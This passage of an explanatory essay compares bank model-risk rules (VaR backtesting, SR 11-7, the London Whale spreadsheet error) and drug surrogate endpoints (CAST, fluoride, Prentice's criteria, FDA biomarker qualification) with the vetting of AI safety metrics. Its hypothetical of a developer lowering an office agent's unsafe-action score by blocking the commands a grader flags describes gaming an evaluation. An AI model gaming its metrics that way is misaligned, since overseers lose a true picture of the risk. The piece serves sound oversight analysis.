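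A second defence is that VaR works better inside a bank than in a regulator's formula. A risk manager can see the positions behind the figure, break it down by trading desk, investigate sudden jumps, and run separate stress tests for a crash. For that purpose, VaR mainly has to rise when risk rises. During the crisis it still did so to some extent at three of the five banks, where its correlation with the size of the next day's profit or loss ranged from 0.13 to 0.39. These banks' VaRs generally tracked those swings better than the GARCH alternatives did. The correlation was not significant at the other two banks.

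The capital rule also depended on the level of VaR being right, including in a crisis, because it multiplied VaR to set the capital requirement. If VaR was half what it should have been, so was the requirement. Banks used the daily VaRs in O'Brien and Szerszen's data both internally and for the capital rule, so they did not keep a more accurate figure for themselves. In the terms that apply to AI metrics, supervisors had accepted VaR for a more demanding context of use than the one in which it worked best.

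### The repairs

In 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed VaR. A bank calculates what its current positions would have lost in a year of severe market stress, and holds capital against that figure on top of ordinary VaR. This keeps the last crisis in the calculation even after a few calm years, although the next crisis may look different.

A larger overhaul, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replaces VaR in the capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a chosen cutoff. Beyond the 99% cutoff, the two invented portfolios now look very different. The first has an expected shortfall of $12 million and the second $90 million. (The Basel standard averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes instead of the worst 1%.)

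But expected shortfall is harder to estimate because it depends on the rarest losses. The second portfolio loses $801 million on 1 day in 1,000, so there is a 78% chance that a bank's 250 days of data would include no such loss. The bank would then probably estimate an expected shortfall of about $11 million, and the dangerous portfolio would look slightly safer than the other. O'Brien and Szerszen found the same problem in real data. During the crisis, one version of expected shortfall they tested greatly understated banks' losses on days when those losses exceeded VaR.

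The FRTB still uses VaR for backtesting, since exceptions are easy to count, and it applies the test to individual trading desks as well as to the whole bank. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers the desk-level tests, which matter because one desk's high estimate can offset another's low one in the bank's total. A desk with more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year must stop using its own model to calculate capital. This limit is lenient, since by the Committee's 1996 probabilities, a desk with exceptions on 5% of days instead of the intended 1% would stay within it about half the time. Desks must also pass other tests, including profit-and-loss attribution, which checks whether the risk model's daily results match those from the bank's full pricing systems.

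Even with these changes, banks still have a reason to report low risk. The main protection against underreporting is the standardised approach, a formula written by regulators. A bank must use it when its own model fails and may choose to use it otherwise. The international standard also limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital requirement below the standardised result.

Some banks have decided that their own models are no longer worth the trouble. The Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already under the new rules, chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Even after proposals to soften the rules, the industry expected only a small increase in the use of banks' own models (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Tougher validation may lead companies to stop submitting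 a metric. Bank regulators can accept that because they have their own formula to fall back on, but AI regulators have no such formula for the rate of unsafe actions.

The overhaul is also far behind schedule. The EU's version was due to apply in full from January 2027, but in June the European Commission decided to postpone it until the end of 2029 so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage to American and British ones (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). EU governments and the European Parliament had six months to veto the delay. The Commission also plans permanent changes, again to keep conditions level with the United States (Wilkes, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, 2026).

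American regulators published their own proposal in March 2026. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes its treatment of market risk as a "more restrictive hybrid approach". EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that on 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected the final rules shortly but gave no date. Until those rules take effect, large American banks that use their own models will keep calculating trading capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

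## What does model-risk guidance require before a bank uses a model?

Backtesting exposes a bad risk model only after a bank has relied on it. American supervisors also had guidance on what should happen first, and it applied to every kind of model, from loan approvals to trading limits. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, stood from April 2011 until April 2026. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

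The guidance addressed model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The two main causes it gave were errors in a model and the use of a sound model for something its designers never intended, such as pricing restaurant loans with a model of mortgage defaults in wealthy suburbs.

The guidance defined "model" broadly enough to cover quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates, even when the inputs were expert judgements. The method behind the invented company's 0 in 3,000 would probably have qualified, since it turns transcripts into grades and grades into an estimated rate.

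### The 2011 procedure

Suppose a bank wanted to predict how many of its small-business loans would default within a year. Under the 2011 guidance, the model's developers had to start by stating its purpose clearly. They then had to document the theory, data and assumptions in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and where it was weak. If they used data on shops because they had none on restaurants, they had to say so and justify the substitution. They also had to test the model under extreme conditions to find out where it stopped working.

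The bank then had the model validated, generally by people who had not built it, did not plan to use it, and had no stake in the result. They first reviewed its conceptual soundness by asking whether the design made sense and how it compared with alternatives. One tool was sensitivity analysis. For example, if a tiny rise in interest rates doubles the predicted defaults, the model may be unstable.

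Outcomes analysis compared the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and there were 310. If loans defaulted independently, the count would usually fall within about 30 of the prediction. But a recession makes many firms fail together, so the reviewers had to work out whether the model had left something out, whether it used the wrong formula, or whether the year was simply unlucky. A backtest, which is one form of outcomes analysis, had to use a period that was not used to build the model. Good results on data that the developers had set aside were useful, but the guidance explicitly said they were no substitute for a backtest.

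Monitoring continued for as long as the bank used the model, with a review at least once a year. Staff checked that the data were still accurate and that nobody had changed the code without approval. They also tracked overrides, the cases where someone ignored the model's answer. If loan officers often overruled the model and did better, the model probably needed revision. The bank was supposed to test an adjusted model and the original against the same outcomes before replacing the original.

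A bank was not supposed to use a model with significant deficiencies, except under very tight constraints. If the bank lacked the data to validate a model, it had to record that, tell users and senior managers, and add other controls to compensate.

These requirements all depended on what the guidance called "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. Reviewers need technical skill to find an error and enough standing to stop the launch if they find one. The guidance also warned against relying on a model's users to critique it, because they are less likely to question a result that favours them.

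Banks had to apply the same principles to models they bought. The vendor was supposed to explain the design, share test results and disclose limitations. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank had to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models, and check the model's predictions against its own outcomes. An AI regulator is in a similar position when a developer submits a metric, except that a bank can choose another vendor.

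### JPMorgan's new VaR model

In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was over its VaR limit. The bank raised the limit temporarily and brought in a new VaR model at the end of the month. According to a US Senate subcommittee's March 2013 report, the new model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The office's credit-derivatives portfolio then grew from $51 billion to $157 billion within the quarter and produced the $6.2 billion "London Whale" loss.

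Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* recounts the Senate findings that the analyst who wrote the model worked for the traders and had never built a VaR model before. He also ran the model, with key trading data uploaded by hand every day.

JPMorgan's independent validators approved the model. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the validators knew the calculation ran through spreadsheets and involved copying and pasting. They made approval conditional on a plan to automate it, which the office never carried out. The 2011 guidance had described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk".

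One formula was wrong. To measure how far a rate had moved, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

intended: (104 − 100) ÷ 102 = 3.9%

actual: (104 − 100) ÷ 204 = 2.0%

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every movement came out half as large as it should. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, though it couldn't tell how much lower VaR was as a result, or when the error had entered the spreadsheet. The validators may never have seen it. The error doesn't explain the whole drop in VaR from $132 million to $66 million, because the model's method had also changed.

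The validators could still have caught the problem by comparing the new model's results with the old one's. According to the task force, they thought this unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate. The guidance asked for nearly the opposite. Comparing the new model's results with actual losses could also have caught the problem quickly. If daily results follow a bell curve and a bank reports half its true 99% VaR, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days. Over 20 trading days, there is a 72% chance of two or more such losses, compared with under 2% for an accurate model.

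JPMorgan arguably didn't follow the guidance. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) conceded that scrutiny of the office had not kept pace with the growing complexity of its activities. An accurate VaR might not have prevented the loss, either. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and the trading continued. Still, independent staff had validated the model, so a supervisor who checked only for that would have found no problem. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model that substantially lowers reported risk when a bank adopts it. Regulators could easily apply the same rule to AI metrics, where a new test or grader can also improve a score without any change in the system.

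### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps the outline of the procedure (a statement of purpose, conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring, effective challenge and checks on vendors' models) but is much less specific about how a bank should do these things. The table draws on both texts and on a law firm's comparison of them, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

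| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Generally no role in building or using the model, and no stake in the verdict | Enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Possible where data are scarce, with disclosure and extra controls | Also possible for "an urgent business need", with similar precautions |
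| Board of directors | Board or its delegates approve policies every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Vendor's model becomes unavailable | Bank needs a contingency plan | No mention |
| Simple spreadsheet arithmetic | Could count as a model | Does not count as a model |

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many or complex models may also need it. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that they did not have to validate their models annually.

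The 2011 guidance was never formally binding, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", and Sullivan & Cromwell note that this left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it. The new text is clear that it sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but not simply because validation is missing.

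Some of this is defensible, because reviewing a trivial model every year takes skilled people away from the important ones. Under the new guidance, banks should concentrate on material models, judging materiality by a model's purpose and how much depends on its output. The guidance generally treats models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, and a safety metric submitted to get permission for a release would belong in that group.

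The exception for urgent business needs is harder to defend. JPMorgan's investment office was over its limit in January 2012 and could easily have claimed an urgent need. The narrower definition of a model would still cover JPMorgan's VaR model, which was a complex method even though it ran on spreadsheets. But it would exclude dividing 0 unsafe actions by 3,000 tasks, which is simple arithmetic, and the AI grader that produced the 0 falls under another exclusion.

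### Can a bank validate a generative model?

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's ordinary risk management still applies to them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of AI.

Banks had been arguing about this before April. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net, reports that most had classified Microsoft's Copilot as a productivity tool so that they could give it to staff without validating it. An unnamed head of AI at a large global bank defended that approach, saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model." (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which others build applications.) The objection to validation is that the old procedure requires a reviewer to explain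 why a model should work and then backtest it, but generative models are opaque and rarely give the same answer twice.

Bank of America and Goldman Sachs nevertheless validated generative models by default. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk leader at Citi, wants banks to classify both the AI system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before deployment. He concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense and that validation can't be exhaustive. He would supplement it with a library of approved prompts and with human review, which he considers the most important control against invented answers. He based his recommendation on testing but did not publish the results, citing confidentiality.

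The two sides disagree less than it seems. The head of AI has a point, because validation under the 2011 guidance began with a purpose and a foundation model has no single purpose. But "Summarise this loan file for a credit officer who will read the original" is a purpose, and a bank can test how often the summaries leave out a missed payment. Although varying answers make this harder, the bank can run each file many times and report the omission rate. If credit officers stop reading the original, calling Copilot a productivity tool doesn't reduce the risk that they overlook a missed payment.

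In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks judge risk more by consequences and autonomy than by technical sophistication. It says a simple agent that can initiate payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Some principles of model risk management may still help, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but banks may adapt them to systems that give varying answers or that vendors keep updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, so they can still mostly decide for themselves whether to validate Copilot.

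### Applying the procedure to a developer's metric

A regulator vetting the office agent's score has to validate the test, the grader and the calculation, which is a narrower job than validating the agent. Much of the 2011 procedure suits that job. The company can document its assumptions, and reviewers can do a sensitivity analysis by rewording the tasks or giving the same transcripts to a second grader. If the second grader finds 12 unsafe actions where the first found none, the regulator learns that the score depends on the grader, without having to run the agent again. Whenever the company changes its test, it can run the old and new versions on the same agent, a kind of comparison that JPMorgan's validators skipped.

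Effective challenge is harder to transfer to AI developers. A bank loses its own money when a trading model is wrong, so at least some of its managers want to find the error. When the office agent deletes a client's records, much of the damage falls on the client. The developer's reviewers may be as skilled as a bank's, but the company has less to lose by ignoring them when they ask to delay a launch. The regulator therefore has more reason to check whether they have ever succeeded in delaying one.

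The largest gap is in outcomes analysis, because before release there are no real outcomes to compare with the score. Even 500 new simulated tasks, though valuable, would resemble set-aside data, which is not a substitute for a backtest under the 2011 guidance.

After release, the company could backtest its claim of fewer than 1 unsafe action in 1,000 tasks. If staff checked 10,000 randomly chosen real tasks and the true rate was exactly 1 in 1,000, they should find about 10 unsafe actions. Staff have to do this checking because a misused password may never be noticed otherwise, whereas a trading loss shows up in a bank's accounts the same day.

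This doesn't work for the worst failures. Suppose the agent wipes a client's entire database once in every 10 million tasks. The check of 10,000 tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a case. Yet at a million tasks a day, it would happen about every ten days, and the regulator would learn the rate only as clients lost their databases. If a failure is even rarer and much more harmful, waiting for a single case is unacceptable, and the developer will probably have replaced the agent long before anyone could estimate the rate.

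Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that could not backtest a model was expected to tell the decision-makers and compensate with other controls. For the office agent, those controls might be backups that it can't reach and human approval before any mass deletion. A good score on the 3,000 tasks would not justify removing these controls, because the tasks provide almost no evidence about failures this rare.

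## Why can a drug improve a surrogate endpoint and still harm patients?

Drug regulators also have to decide before they have seen every outcome. A trial that waits for strokes or fractures may need thousands of patients and several years, so companies often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome patients care about. Researchers have since compared many surrogates with the real outcomes and found that some drugs that improved the surrogate killed people.

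### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats that start in its main pumping chambers. These can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Studies had found that survivors with more extra beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well their hearts pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively.

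The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reported that the drugs had also become very popular for suppressing benign extra beats, while advertisements in medical journals played down their ability to cause arrhythmias. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. According to *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* (Fleming, 2005), many people were so confident in the drugs that they thought it unethical to give trial patients a placebo.

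The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. It took heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Patients first tried the study drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats decreased enough were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had reached this stage. The drugs had therefore already reduced extra beats, the surrogate endpoint, in every patient who entered the placebo comparison.

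The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death was 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess deaths. The investigators stopped testing both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, in 1991, partly because of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

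Doctors could hardly have noticed this harm in their own practices. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without them. Fainting and nonlethal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so milder side effects would not have revealed the danger either.

Nobody has established exactly why the patients died. One proposal, which Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe, involves re-entry, in which an electrical signal circles through heart tissue and keeps setting it off. After a signal passes, the tissue needs a moment to recover, so there is always a stretch of unresponsive tissue behind the signal:

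length of unresponsive tissue = signal speed × recovery time

Suppose the heart's electrical signal travels at 40 cm per second and the tissue behind it takes a quarter of a second to recover. The 10 cm of tissue behind the signal then cannot respond, so a signal circling a 7 cm loop around a scar reaches tissue that has not recovered and dies out. If a drug halves the signal's speed, the unresponsive stretch shrinks to 5 cm and the signal can keep circling. Encainide and flecainide slow the signal. They may have removed many of the extra beats while making the heart more vulnerable to those that remained.

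### Denser bone that still broke

Doctors reasoned about osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, in much the same way. People with less dense bones have more fractures, and sodium fluoride makes bone denser. In a four-year trial published in 1990, 202 women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures took calcium plus either 75 mg of fluoride a day or a placebo.

Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35% compared with placebo. Yet the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo, and chance is unlikely to explain that. Most of the fractures outside the spine were incomplete, but the risk of complete ones was also about twice as high on fluoride.

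Fluoride replaces part of the crystal structure of bone mineral and forms fluorapatite, which makes the tissue denser but more brittle, according to IFP, a think tank. *Fluoride and Bone* (Lindsay, 1990), an editorial published alongside the trial, says the new bone may also be disorganised, like immature bone. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, not how well the bone is built. The scan is a useful guide to fracture risk in untreated women because low density usually goes with weak bone, but fluoride added mineral without adding strength.

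Lindsay expected people to argue about the fluoride dose, and 75 mg may have been too much. But Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the available trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* and found no reduction in spinal fractures. Higher doses increased non-spinal fractures and stomach problems. IFP considers fluoride an exception because most other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone. The FDA did eventually qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint, in December 2025.

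### How the link between proxy and outcome breaks

Suppressing extra heartbeats may have done some good, but encainide and flecainide probably also affected survival through another effect on the heart, which a count of extra beats couldn't detect. Doctors call this an off-target effect.

Fluoride instead changed the proxy without improving the bone strength it stood for. HIV provides a clearer example. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to infect their babies, but the virus causes both the low count and the infections. Fleming points out that the drug interleukin-2 can raise the count but doesn't reduce the amount of virus, so there is no reason to expect it to protect the baby.

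Sometimes a treatment blocks only one of several paths to the harm. Surgical patients who carry the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in their noses are at risk of infected wounds. In a trial of 4,000 surgical patients, 4.6% of those who received a nasal antibiotic still carried the bacterium after surgery, compared with 21.3% of those on placebo. But the rates of wound infection were nearly the same, at 2.3% with the antibiotic and 2.4% with placebo. Bacteria on the skin or in the gut can also infect a wound, and the antibiotic may not have reached those.

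A proxy can also make a good drug look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. When researchers planned a trial of the drug gamma-interferon, they considered using bacterial killing as the main measure so that the trial could be smaller and shorter. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing. If the researchers had relied on the proxy, they would probably have abandoned the drug.

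### Prentice's criteria

In April 1989, the month CAST stopped its two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Under his definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice wrote his two main criteria in terms of event rates over time, but in simpler notation they are:

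P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Under the first criterion, the surrogate must help predict the outcome. Under the second, once the surrogate is known, the treatment must give no further information about the outcome. In CAST, this would mean that two patients with the same history of extra beats had the same risk of death, whether or not they took flecainide. (Prentice also excluded cases where a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.)

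Correlation across patients satisfies only the first criterion, and relying on it can mislead. Patients with kidney failure often have a low hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, and the drug Epogen raises it. In a trial of 1,233 patients with kidney failure, those whose hematocrit was 10 points higher had about a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by almost 10 points more than the standard dose, so those data suggested it would lead to at least 25% fewer deaths, as Fleming explained in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Instead, the death rate was 30% higher on the high dose, partly because the drug promotes blood clots. Fleming and Powers (2012) stress in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* that the correlation held in both dose groups.

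This sounds impossible, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Each group has 1,000 patients.

| Hematocrit | Standard dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 patients, 240 die (30%) | 200 patients, 100 die (50%) |
| High | 200 patients, 30 die (15%) | 800 patients, 200 die (25%) |
| Total | 270 die | 300 die |

On either dose, patients with a high hematocrit die half as often as those with a low one. The high dose puts 600 more patients in the high-hematocrit row, but more people die. Prentice's second criterion requires the death rates within each row to match between doses. At the standard-dose rates, the high-dose group would have 60 + 120 = 180 deaths. It has 300 because the drug raises the risk of death at both levels of hematocrit.

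Patients also differ in ways unrelated to the drug. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink during treatment tend to live longer, but they may have been stronger to begin with. If so, a drug that shrinks more tumours won't necessarily help anyone live longer.

The second criterion is hard to use. To check it, researchers need the data on the true outcome that they hoped to avoid collecting. Even then, a study that finds no difference between treatments at the same surrogate value may just have been too small to detect one. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his standard.

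A drug can also harm patients even if it raises a proxy on average and a higher proxy benefits patients on average. Suppose the drug raises the proxy in 60 patients and lowers it in 40, and a higher proxy benefits only those 40. Both average effects are positive, but the drug harms 40 people and helps nobody. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) concludes that Prentice's criterion and several later ones fail to rule it out.

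### Comparing trials instead of patients

A regulator mainly wants to know whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome, and the natural way to find out is to compare many treatments. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence that the two measures are correlated in individual patients. They also ask for evidence of trial-level surrogacy, meaning that a treatment's effect on the surrogate closely tracks its effect on the outcome across separate trials. Because random assignment makes the comparison within each trial fair, this pattern can't arise just because stronger patients do better on both measures.

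Each trial becomes one point on a graph, with its effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. Suppose six trials of similar drugs gave these results:

| Trial | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in a blood marker, compared with placebo (points) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | 0 | −1 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 20 |

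The best-fitting straight line through the points is:

deaths prevented = 2 × fall in marker − 6

R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the line accounts for. The six results average 8 deaths prevented, and their squared distances from that average add up to 308. Their squared distances from the line add up to 28, so R-squared is 1 − 28/308, or 0.91.

That is high, but there is no obvious value at which a surrogate becomes good enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit after allowing for uncertainty. In the example, the line crosses zero at a fall of 3 points, but a new trial won't land exactly on the line. For a fall of 5 points, the line predicts 4 deaths prevented, with a 95% prediction interval from about 4 extra deaths to 12 prevented.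 For a fall of 7 points, it predicts 8 deaths prevented, and the interval runs from just above 0 to 16. The surrogate threshold effect is therefore about 7 points. A company whose drug lowers the marker by 5 points has improved the surrogate but can't yet predict a benefit with confidence. (A real analysis would also allow for the error in each trial's own estimates.)

Few surrogates reliably predict how a treatment will affect the outcome that matters to patients. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which, for 52% of surrogates, treatment effects on the surrogate had a correlation of 0.7 or less with treatment effects on overall survival, so they explained at most 49% of the variation in survival effects. Blood pressure is one of the reliable surrogates, but showing this took studies with a total of 500,000 patients, partly because researchers had to check each class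 of drug separately. Even so, lower blood pressure predicts a reduction in strokes much better than a reduction in heart failure.

Fleming said in his talk that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." In colon cancer, for example, 18 comparisons from 15 trials showed that treatments that delayed death or the cancer's return over three years also improved survival over five. But that surrogate is very close to the outcome and saves only two years of waiting.

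### When the next drug works differently

Suppose a seventh trial tests a drug with a different mechanism. The drug lowers the marker by 12 points, so the line predicts that it will prevent 18 deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 9 to 27. Instead, it causes 15 extra deaths per 1,000. When researchers refit the line to all seven trials, R-squared drops from 0.91 to 0.02. The first six results were accurate, but they came from drugs that acted in a similar way.

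Trials of statins showed that lowering LDL cholesterol was associated with better survival. The drug torcetrapib, taken with a statin, lowered LDL further and also raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. But the organisers of a trial of the combination stopped it early because more patients were dying than on the statin alone. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may explain the extra deaths. Fleming and Powers warn against assuming that a surrogate that is valid for one class of drug is valid for another.

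People can also apply a finding of harm too broadly. CAST enrolled a narrow group of heart attack survivors, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

Any safety score has the same limitation, because evidence that it works when a system is changed in one way may not hold when the system is changed in another. Suppose that among 20 earlier office agents, those with fewer unsafe actions in the simulated firm also did less damage to clients, mainly because their developers had trained them better to respect permissions. The company now reduces its new agent's count to 0 by blocking the 40 commands that most often led the grader to record an unsafe action. This improves the score without making the agent any better at respecting permissions, much as fluoride made bone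 denser without making it stronger.

Or the company could make the agent ask for approval before every step. In the test, a simulated user reads each request carefully and refuses the dangerous ones. Real users may get tired of the requests and approve everything, including things they would once have checked, so the damage could rise while the score falls. In either case, the record of the 20 earlier agents would not justify relying on the score, so a regulator should ask how the company lowered it and require new evidence if the method is new.

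## How does a drug regulator qualify a new measure?

Even when a surrogate endpoint has a long record, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and which drugs and patients it covers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can decide this separately from any particular drug, through its Biomarker Qualification Program. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a process in the body, such as a protein in the blood or a feature on a scan. Some biomarkers serve as surrogate endpoints, while others help doctors choose patients or watch for side effects. Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any company can use it for the stated purpose without having to justify it again. European AI law has no equivalent process for qualifying measures.

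### Three submissions and a ruling

Congress gave the program its present form in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The applicant, which may be a company, a university or a non-profit consortium, starts with a letter of intent. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2026) asks for statements of the need for the biomarker and its context of use. The FDA publishes a summary of the letter. If the agency accepts the project, the applicant writes a qualification plan and works out with the agency what evidence is missing. An applicant who has changed the biomarker since the letter must explain how and why. The third submission, the full qualification package, contains the methods and results. The FDA reviews it and decides whether to qualify the biomarker.

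The context of use can change during qualification. Tufts Medical Center proposed two scores for knee osteoarthritis that would show how patients respond to treatment. The FDA (2019) accepted the project but advised Tufts to begin with a prognostic use, in which the scores help select suitable patients for a trial. This is a smaller claim, and an error does less harm. If a score selects the wrong patients, the company wastes a trial, but if it wrongly shows that a drug works, patients may take a useless drug for years. An AI regulator could likewise first accept the office agent's rate of unsafe actions as a way to choose which agents to inspect closely, and only later consider it as grounds for release.

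A final ruling can be very narrow. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) qualified a blood enzyme, GLDH, as a sign of liver damage from drugs. The usual liver enzymes also rise when muscle is injured, so the FDA qualified GLDH for trial participants whose muscle disease or injury makes those tests hard to read. Doctors must use it alongside the standard tests. The FDA also noted in the ruling that nobody has studied GLDH in patients who already have liver disease. In a similar ruling on the office agent's metric, a regulator might note that nobody has tried it on sessions longer than a day.

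A ruling saves work only if the officials who review individual drugs rely on it. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), applicants don't know whether reviewers will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. The paper's working group came largely from drug companies, which would benefit from firmer guarantees. Still, an applicant has little reason to spend years seeking a ruling that another office may reopen.

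### Bone density takes twelve years

In 2013 a group of academics began the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE). A trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, runs for three to five years and costs more than $500 million. IFP cites estimates that a trial measuring bone density instead could need only 500 to 1,000 people and cost under $100 million.

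SABRE looked like an easy case. Doctors had used density scans since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial had measured density, so the team needed no new patients. It needed the individual records from old trials, because published averages would not let it apply one definition of a fracture throughout or convert readings between makes of scanner. The final collection covered 52 trials and 160,000 patients, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025). (ASBMR is the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, which supported the project.)

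Far fewer trials could be used to test the main question, whether a drug's effect on hip density after 24 months predicts its effect on fractures. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) used 14 placebo-controlled trials for spinal fractures seen on X-rays and 15 for fractures that came to a doctor's attention.

| | Spinal fractures on X-ray | All clinical fractures |
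|---|---|---|
| Trials | 14 | 15 |
| R-squared (95% confidence interval) | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) |
| Density gain over placebo that predicts fewer fractures | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

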